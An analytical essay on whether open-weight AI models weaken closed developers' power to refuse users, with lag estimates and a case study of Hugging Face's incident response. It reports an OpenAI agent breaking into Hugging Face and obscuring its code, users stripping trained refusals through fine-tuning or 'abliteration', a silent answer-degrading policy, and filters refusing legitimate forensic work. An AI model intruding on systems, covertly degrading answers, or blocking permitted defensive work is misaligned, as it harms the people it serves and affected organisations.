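# Do open-weight AI models limit the power of closed developers to refuse?

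## What closed developers can withhold, and what would limit that power

A large trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Producing the weights is the expensive part of building a model. Some developers publish them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without asking permission. Models released this way are called open-weight models, and they include Llama, from the American company Meta, and two from Chinese companies, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Other developers keep the weights to themselves. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, only by sending requests over the internet to a service that the developer or a licensed partner runs.

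The developer of a closed model decides who may use it, for which tasks and on what terms. These decisions are gatekeeping, and a refusal is any resulting denial of use, from declining a single question to ending a supply contract. A refusal's effect depends on what the refused user can get elsewhere. One view is that open-weight models have removed most of that effect, because anyone a closed developer turns down can download a substitute. The opposing view is that open models trail the frontier, the highest capability any model has reached at a given date, by enough that closed developers still control the most valuable and most dangerous uses.

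### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, treats the availability of the weights as the key variable that makes a model open. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, likewise count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the code and training data stay private and the licence forbids certain uses. This is a weaker standard than open source in the full sense. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without the training data and code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*, and most developers who call their models open withhold at least one of the two. But the weights are what matter for who can refuse whom, because anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

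A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take the model back. It can ask sites to stop distributing the files, but users can keep and share the copies they have. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". According to Kapoor and colleagues, the developer also doesn't see users' requests by default, whether they run the model on their own computers, on rented cloud servers or through a hosting provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware and sells access to them. A hosting provider does know which models its customers use, so developers and hosts could agree on some monitoring, but a user who dislikes the arrangement can move to another host.

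Licences do little to stop people from using open-weight models in ways the developer forbids. Özcan and colleagues cite Chinese users who allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes that its terms explicitly prohibited. Users can also remove refusals that the developer trained into the weights before release. One method is fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions another, called "abliteration".

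A closed developer keeps all of these powers. Happe and colleagues connect its position with "structured access", the researcher Shevlane's idea that people should reach dangerous capabilities only through a controlled interface, where the provider can monitor, log and restrict what they do. They reviewed the abuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish and concluded that people do get round the protections. But a closed developer that discovers a bypass can suspend the account or change the filter for everyone's next request, while a publisher of weights can only try to do better with its next model.

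### Six ways of refusing

Closed developers can refuse at several points, from the single answer up to the whole business relationship.

- A developer can train the model to decline certain requests. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, the main public repository of open-weight models, Anthropic's Opus refused to help with the forensic work, as Happe and colleagues report. They attribute this to the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which may include filters as well as training; from outside the two are hard to tell apart.
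- Separate software can screen requests and answers. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulate human behaviour, toxic speech included, and who use models without safety filters because most closed ones would suppress that output. A filter can also work without the user's knowledge. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew it after researchers protested.
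- Bans cover whole accounts or regions. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already excluded customers in China, extended the ban to any company in which firms from unsupported regions hold more than 50 percent, wherever that company operates. In Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the developer explained that Chinese firms had been getting in through subsidiaries abroad.
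- Contract terms rule out uses in advance. Anthropic's *Vertex commercial terms* (2024), for customers who reach Claude through Google's cloud, forbid building a competing product or training competing models without express approval. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* bind the customer to a usage policy and to the list of supported regions.
- Under a restricted release, only approved users get the model, or its most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, having claimed that the model could find thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. It later extended Project Glasswing, its programme for approved users, to about 150 more organisations.
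- Finally, a developer can end supply to a customer. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop providing models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. In OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, the company said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and pointed to earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies.

A trained refusal or a filter blocks one task. The user can take that task to another model and keep paying the developer for everything else, so the developer loses little and the user perhaps not much more. A ban or cutoff ends every use at once, and the developer loses all its revenue from that customer.

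### The claim, in two forms, and who argues what

The commercial version of the claim is that refusing hurts the developer more than the user, who can switch to an open model while the developer loses a sale and possibly a customer. CSET lists part of this mechanism among the risks of openness: people may choose open models instead of paying for closed ones, which would reduce developers' revenue and therefore their incentive to invest in expensive research.

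The political form of the argument is that a refusal cannot change what governments and political movements do, because they will do the same thing with a different model. In a stronger version, refusal helps create the substitute. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), the unavailability of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products in China spurred the growth of domestic models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. The causal link is plausible but hard to test, and a market of that size would probably have drawn Chinese companies in anyway.

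Prominent advocates of open models stop well short of either form. Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 authors, argue that the developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable behaviour and so imposes a single view on everyone, even though people increasingly get information through these models. Once the weights are public, others can modify the model to behave differently, and so they share the power to decide what is acceptable. That would be true even if the open model were mediocre, and it doesn't show how much a user loses when a closed model refuses. They also give reasons to expect open models to be at a disadvantage. Developers of open models generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers learn from, and users customise open models so heavily that usage fragments and economies of scale weaken.

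Konwinski, a computer scientist who wants the frontier to stay open, describes gatekeeping as a power already in effect. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where taking part in research depends on the consent of a few people at a few private companies, and notes that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars. He proposes a research commons funded by public and philanthropic money, but concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories.

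Brooks made a similar argument in a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He objected to what he saw as a pattern at OpenAI and Meta of publishing models behind the frontier and keeping their best ones closed. OpenAI had released its open-weight GPT-OSS two days before the closed GPT-5, and had approved the release partly because GPT-OSS was the weaker model. Brooks argued that if the pattern held, users and businesses would have to rent capable AI from a handful of firms, which he called "digital feudalism".

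Both complaints make sense only if being refused does harm. Konwinski and Brooks therefore supply much of the case for the opposing view, that closed developers keep decisive leverage, though they regret that this is so. Anthropic endorses such leverage in its statement on regional restrictions, at least for China, because companies there could use its models for military and intelligence services or advance their own AI through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The restrictions are justified only if Chinese companies cannot get something just as good without Anthropic.

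CSET presents arguments on both sides without choosing between them. Opening a model spreads control over its use among many people, and lets universities and small companies work with it without relying on a closed service. But few companies can afford to build large models, so everyone else depends on what those companies decide to publish, and the companies keep much of the know-how even when they release the weights. CSET also advised policymakers not to assume that open models would always lag significantly behind closed ones.

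Open-weight models make a closed developer's refusals ineffective only if several conditions hold. An open model must be close enough to the refused one to do the task. The user needs hardware or a hosting provider, and people who can make the model work. Enough customers must leave, or credibly threaten to, for the developer to notice. Governments must also be able to switch under their own security and procurement rules. And someone must keep publishing new models, because a downloaded model does not improve by itself. If one of these conditions fails, the refusal becomes effective again for the uses that depended on it.

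### Leverage

The cost of a refusal to the user can be put as a sum. Take the value of a task with the refusing model, then subtract the value of the same task with the best alternative, after deducting the cost of switching to it:

leverage = value with the refusing model − (value with the best alternative − switching cost)

All values are net of the price the user pays, so that different cases can be compared. None of the writers above uses this method, and the numbers that follow are invented.

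Suppose a task is worth 100 to a company with a closed model and 80 with an open-weight one, and that moving to the open model costs 10 in engineering and testing. The move leaves the company with 70, so the closed developer's leverage is 30. If a second closed developer offers a model with which the task is worth 95, switching to it might cost only 2, because the company just has to point its software at a different service. That would leave the company with 93 and reduce the first developer's leverage to 7.

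The open model no longer affects the leverage. If it improved from 80 to 90, the leverage would still be 7. At a switching cost of 10, it would have to be worth more than 103 to become the best alternative, which would make it better than the model the company lost. Here the rival limits the first developer's power. If the rival also refuses, whether because the two have similar policies or because a government pressures both, the open model becomes the best alternative and the leverage returns to 30. So the fact that a refused customer coped is not evidence about open models unless we know where the customer went.

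The length of the refusal matters too, because the user incurs the switching cost once but loses the difference in quality for as long as the refusal lasts. Suppose the task is worth 100 a year with the closed model and 80 with the open one, and the switching cost is 10. Over five years, the closed model brings 500 and the open one 390, so the leverage is 110, or 22 a year. The longer the refusal lasts, the larger the share of the leverage that comes from the gap in quality.

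The same numbers show that the commercial and political forms of the claim depend on different comparisons. The commercial form compares the developer's leverage with its own loss. If the developer earned a profit of 15 from the company, refusing service hurts the company more than the developer when the leverage is 30, but hurts the developer more when the leverage is 7. In the political form, the user might be a government and the task one the developer objects to. If the government can turn only to the open model, it gets 70 instead of 100, and the project goes ahead in a poorer version. If the developer instead withholds all service until the government abandons some policy, a government that weighs only these values gives in only if the policy is worth less to it than the leverage, here 30. A government or movement that cares enough about its policy will accept a large loss, and could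 do so even without a good open model.

When OpenAI decided to end Cursor's access to its models, the loss to Cursor looked modest. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as writing that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of user traffic. He also complained that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Switching was also easy. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, or with their own API keys, the access codes OpenAI uses to bill users directly. Tom Brown, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

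However, a rival limits a closed developer's power to refuse only while the rival keeps selling. According to AI Central's newsletter article *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access too.

OpenAI never completed the cutoff. It had set 12 November as the last day but extended access, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed guesses about the motive from the technology site TechCrunch. One is that OpenAI did not want to abandon a popular coding tool while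 trying to raise revenue before its stock-market listing. If that is right, OpenAI reversed its decision because the cutoff would have hurt its own business, as the commercial form predicts.

Still, OpenAI may have got roughly what it wanted from the threat, though the public terms are too vague to tell. It had said in August that it would supply no future models to Cursor, and its strongest model, Astra, was about to appear. The December agreement included Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement also included stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs.

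### Threshold uses and contest uses

Closed developers' leverage changes as open-weight models improve. Two measures describe how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The lag is how long an open-weight model takes to match a level of capability after a closed model first reaches it. The level gap is the difference in capability between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day.

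Some tasks, such as sorting customer complaints or translating an instruction manual, need only a fixed level of capability, regardless of what anyone else has. For these threshold uses, progress at the frontier stops mattering to the user once an open model is good enough. The developer's leverage then depends on the cost and effort of switching and any difference in price. A refusal therefore delays the user by about as long as open models lag behind closed ones, plus the time needed to set up the open model.

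Other tasks, such as securities trading and much of warfare, are worth doing only if one does them better than an opponent. For these tasks, the user cares about how far open models trail closed ones in capability. Waiting does not help, because by the time an open model reaches today's frontier, an opponent with access to closed models will have a better one.

A simple model makes the difference plain. Let capability at the frontier rise by *g* points a month, and let open models follow *L* months behind. A refused user with a threshold use waits *L* months and is then served. A refused user with a contest use is *g* × *L* points behind on every single day. With a lag of six months and progress of 2 points a month, the first waits half a year and the second is 12 points behind, this year and next year. If progress doubles to 4 points a month and the lag stays the same, the wait is still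 six months but the gap grows to 24 points. A steady lag, in other words, is compatible with rising leverage. (How much a gap of 12 points is worth is a separate matter; in some contests it decides everything and in others luck or money swamps it.)

Computer security contains both kinds of use, those that need only a fixed level of capability and those that depend on being ahead of an opponent. Happe and colleagues write that autonomous penetration testing, in which software tries to break into a network on its own, required closed frontier models until recently, but that newer research finds small models achieving competitive results. Such models may already be good enough for an attacker who only wants to get into some poorly defended network. Finding flaws, however, is a race between attackers and defenders. Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser,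 reported 423 security fixes in April 2026, against an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. If an attacker gets an equally good open model some months later, many of the flaws will already have been fixed, so the delay will have done lasting good.

Whether users need a certain level of capability or need to keep up with a rival often depends more on their situation than on the task. A hospital that writes scheduling software for itself needs code that works. Two scheduling software companies racing to add features each need better code sooner than the other, although their requests to the model are much the same as the hospital's. Similarly, a government that wants to sort through its own citizens' messages needs a certain level of capability and can wait for it, whereas an army that expects to fight another army has to compare its tools with whatever the other side is using.

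## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Several groups now estimate the lag, which matters most for threshold uses, and the level gap, which matters most for contest uses. Their estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from their different methods.

### From test scores to a lag

To measure a lag, analysts need a single scale for all models. They usually build one from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks such as exam questions or programming problems, by combining the scores on many of them into an index. They then take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtract the dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes the calculation as

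lag = D − T

where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model had reached the same score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337. The lag at release was 64 days, counted from when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days, because the lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a stronger open model. Figures for the lag at release therefore understate the lag that a user refused by a closed model usually faces.

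The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Amazon published the weights on 1 December, so the lag was nearly six months instead of three for a user who can't or won't run a Chinese model.

The lag also depends on which release date one uses for the open model. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service before it published the weights, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Counting from the earlier date would shorten the lag, but until 4 November users still needed permission from Moonshot instead of Anthropic. The downloadable version also differs slightly from the hosted one, because Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of its training.

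All these lags are backward-looking: they show how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. A user refused today would rather know how long open models will take to match today's best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run the coding benchmark WeirdML, distinguishes this forward-looking gap from the backward-looking one. Nobody can measure the forward-looking gap until an open model catches up. A short lag in the past suggests that the wait will be short, but it could be longer.

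### Why months and points do not convert

On 3 December the best closed model on Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, so the level gap was 31 points for K3.1 Pro and 45 for Ergo. Under the previous section's simple model of steady progress, dividing these gaps by the frontier's average speed converts them into months. The conversion is less reliable in practice because the frontier stays flat between releases and then jumps.

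A one-point difference in score, which could easily be noise, can change an open model's lag by half a year. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 from 1 January until 1 July, when a new one scores 120. On 1 August, one open model scores 100 and another scores 101. Closed developers reached 100 on 1 January, so the first open model is seven months behind. They didn't reach 101 until 1 July, so the second is one month behind. In points, the two models trail the best closed model by 20 and 19.

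Real data from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, show the same difficulty. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (given as three in its headline), with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap on the index was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points.

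Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart, so a lag of only four months looks odd. The lag is short partly because Epoch is lenient about what counts as catching up. It resamples the benchmark results many times and treats an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Epoch makes no such allowance when it measures the gap in points. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose from four months to six. Uneven steps at the frontier plausibly explain much of the rest.

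The reported lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison, and newspapers tend to print whichever figure they are given. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That is slightly above the 150 of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November. The lag is five months if counted from Gemini's release, and more than eight if counted from GPT-5's on the grounds that K2.6 is about as good.

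### The lag in hours of work

Capability can also be measured in time, which is easier to interpret than index points. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50 percent time horizon. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate in September that open models trailed closed ones by about 4.4 months.

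If time horizons double at regular intervals, and open models follow the same path some months later, the lag translates into a ratio:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag / doubling time)

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. With open models 4.4 months behind, the best closed model can at any moment handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would manage about 6.9 hours.

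As long as the lag and the doubling time stay the same, so does the ratio. The difference in hours does not. Starting from 12 hours and assuming that the trend continues, the figures develop like this:

| Months from the start | Best closed model | Best open model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 5.5 | 24 hours | 13.8 hours | 10.2 hours |
| 11 | 48 hours | 27.6 hours | 20.4 hours |

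Open models' lag in months does not grow here, but the absolute gap in the length of tasks they can complete doubles each time the frontier does. A company that wants a model for ten-hour tasks, and accepts failure half the time, waits about three months for an open one. If a company relies on open models while its competitors always use the best closed one, the competitors' advantage in task length quadruples in 11 months.

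In Mozilla's own fit, however, the lag shrinks, because the horizons of open models double every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The data give only weak support for that projection. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the test suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and the strongest models differ mainly on the long tasks. Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, calls its computation a simplified reproduction. The ratio of task lengths also depends on the doubling time. If the horizons of closed models doubled every three months, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks 2.8 times as long.

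### Tests that developers can prepare for

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, shows how much the measured lag depends on who does the testing. Z.ai described its coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier, and scored 51 against the best closed model's 60. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

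Judging by CAISI's scores on individual tests, the extra months seem to come from tests like PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a whole command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent on it, against 78 for GPT-5.5. The gap was much smaller on three other tests: 98.6 against 100 on a set of competition mathematics problems, 91.4 against 95.5 on a public science test, and 75.3 against 81 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't train on it. But secrecy alone may not explain the result, because PortBench is also a long agentic task, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. The mathematics problems, meanwhile, are now too easy for the leading models to show much of a gap.

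An earlier CAISI evaluation found a bigger discrepancy. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months before. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind, close to GPT-5. CAISI had committed itself to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It then estimated capability with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of success is

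p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when capability and difficulty match. CAISI's published scale is stretched so that 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. On tasks that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI's results call for some caution because it is an American government body testing Chinese products. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, it also ran the strongest closed models with their system-level safeguards off to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on, which makes them less useful on some tasks than one would expect from CAISI's scores.

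*How far behind are open models* reached a similar result without government involvement. Its authors took 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, and set a series of score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. They then measured the time from when a closed model first passed each threshold to when an open model did. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. Across about 110 of these measurements, they found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

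Some of that difference may be an artefact. People who run private benchmarks often use outside hosting providers for Chinese models, to keep the questions from the developer, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to part of the FrontierMath benchmark, which counts as private in the analysis, and this may have made closed models look better. The public and private benchmarks also test different things, and all three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests are private. However, CAISI also found larger gaps on tests that developers had not seen or chosen, and it ran the open models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores to check for errors.

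Developers can get this result without cheating. They can build practice environments that closely resemble the tasks in a public benchmark and train on those, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Closed developers can do this too, but they also have user feedback that open developers generally lack, and they may need a good score less to get noticed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 in the authors' own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

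The gap also varies by task. Mozilla reports that K3 led all models in blind comparisons of website code and came within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which implies that Fable 5 would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Open models were weakest with very long documents. In a test of finding several facts scattered through a text of about a million tokens (words or parts of words), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent. Most of these results come from the developers themselves.

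Such weak spots can disappear quickly. K3.1 Pro, released a few months after K3, came within 20 Elo points of Claude Opus 5.5 in a test of the same kind of professional work, according to kv.by. It also scored 65.7 percent on the newer Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3 had scored 13 percent. K3's near-tie with Sol on the older version was therefore a poor guide to its performance on harder tasks. Other gaps have lasted longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cybersecurity.

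All these measurements also count from the day a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch gives this as one reason why its estimates may be too low. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They also consider a case in which Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Adding those 114 days to Ergo's 175-day lag would give 289 days, or about nine and a half months. That somewhat overstates the lag, because open developers also take time between training and release. The shorter figure is the right one for a refused customer, since nobody could have bought the closed model before it went on sale, but the longer one matters to anyone who competes with the closed developer.

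### Narrowing, widening or neither

Kimi K3 persuaded many people that the gap was closing. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) contrasted the model's results with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Raschka's method puts K3 at 95 days behind when its weights came out. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought it was at least four months behind overall, and more likely six. The blogger conceded that this was fewer months than before, but added that "the months are denser now".

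Cloutier and colleagues make the most detailed case that the gap is narrowing. They argue that one set of benchmarks can't cover the whole history of these models, because people design each benchmark to separate the models of its day and lose interest once most models do well on it. They therefore use different tests for each of three periods: an early period, a reasoning period that began with o1-preview, and an agentic period that began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. At the start of a period, a closed developer jumps ahead. Others then work out how it did so, partly through distillation, and catch up. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each period.

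Three periods are weak evidence of a trend, and the length of the last one depends on which model it starts from. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own agentic tests, and open models needed six months to match it, well over half of 8.5 months. Open models that catch up with the first model of a period may also still trail the frontier. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic was already selling Opus 4.7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 three days later.

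Figures in the same analysis imply that open models took longer to catch up in the agentic period than in the reasoning period if the lag is counted in frontier releases instead of months. Leading closed developers released a new model every 120 days on average in the reasoning period and every 51 days in the agentic one, so the 8.5-month lag covers about two releases and the 4.8-month lag nearly three. Each release may now be a smaller step, but the calculation gives some support to the remark about denser months.

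Other analyses have found no narrowing. In 2025, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reported that 11 months after o1-preview's release, no open model had matched its performance on WeirdML's unusual coding tasks. The later analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests. Epoch's estimate of the gap also rose, from three months to four, but four months is well within the interval around the earlier estimate, and Epoch changed its averaging method between the two.

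Sources disagree about how far open models trailed in mid-2024, which makes any trend since then hard to judge. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Epoch rated it level with the best closed model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Raschka puts it 71 days behind. On the WeirdML benchmark, it was the first open model to match GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4's release. Depending on which estimate is used as the starting point, the gap in 2026 looks wider, about the same or much narrower.

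In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) found that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of just under five months across 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. That average stayed flat for the whole period he studied. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others grew moderately. On the same company's Intelligence Index, however, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not believe this projection and used it to show how easily a trend line can mislead.

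Raschka happened to publish his measurements on the day the line was supposed to reach zero. On the different index he used, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The Intelligence Index had come closer to the prediction. In the autumn, kv.by reported that K3.1 Pro would cut the gap in scores there from 12 points to 3. Most of that narrowing came from a single release, and a new closed model could reverse it.

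Measured in months, the general lag has neither steadily narrowed nor steadily widened since 2024. Coding is the clearest exception, and an important one because so much commercial use of these models is for writing software. A reasonable estimate is that a user refused by closed developers will be three to six months behind on work that resembles public benchmarks. For long or unfamiliar tasks, six to ten months is a safer estimate.

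## What a refused user needs in order to switch to an open model

An open model that trails the best closed one by three to six months may still be good enough for a task, but a refused user also has to get it running. Hugging Face got an open model running in July 2026, after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its security team first sent logs of the intruder's actions to closed models through the developers' own services. The logs contained real attack commands and the code the intruder had used to exploit flaws, so safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

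*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the closed models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic had deliberately made Fable's filters strict. According to the news site The Stack, it had re-released the model on 30 June, after the US government lifted export controls on it, and said that the filters would stop some requests it knew were "likely benign".

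Hugging Face moved the work to GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that CAISI found about as capable as a closed model released six months earlier, and ran it on its own machines. The team used it to put more than 17,000 recorded actions in order, list the passwords and access keys that the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, fuller timeline with about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The intruder had encrypted much of its code and split it into pieces, and the team deciphered most of it using open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, apparently compared with doing it by hand. Opus without its filters might have been faster or more accurate, but nobody has published a side-by-side test.

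Reading the log was a threshold use because the log's difficulty was fixed. Once a model could read it, a better model would have added little. Stopping the agent while it was still moving through the network would have been closer to a contest, in which the attacker's capability matters too. Hugging Face did not get as far as stopping the agent with AI during the attack. Its alerts never formed a single picture while the agent was active, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

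Hugging Face was also an unusually well-equipped user. It hosts open-weight models as a business, so it had the hardware and staff to switch at short notice. Bianco (2026) points out in *The safety penalty* that most organisations have neither. He writes that switching still delayed the response, but doesn't say by how long.

Advocates of open models drew broader conclusions. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026) calls the episode a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. That is true for defenders who can run such a model. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own infrastructure before an attack, and wrote that it was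 not arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

### New rules for defenders

Closed developers later loosened their rules for defenders. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran programmes that relaxed the filters for vetted security staff, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme within days of admitting that its models were responsible (OpenAI, 2026). In August it added a tier called Daybreak Blue, which, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, supports malware analysis and incident response. On 6 October Anthropic merged its two programmes into one with three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers the kind of work that Opus and Fable had refused to do for Hugging Face.

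A defender still needs the developer's permission early enough to use the model during an attack. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants for Defense Access prove their identity, describe their work and normally have to let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, so a company that applied on the first day could have spent nearly half the attack waiting. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that investigates break-ins for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about another week. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

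Approved users may still run into blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did in Anthropic's test of 10 simulated cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they stopped 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under the next tier, Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34. These figures are a poor guide to how often the filters would interrupt an investigation, because the test consists of planning and carrying out attacks, which Defense Access isn't supposed to allow. But investigators handle much of the same material, and Anthropic warns them that they may still get refusals for permitted work.

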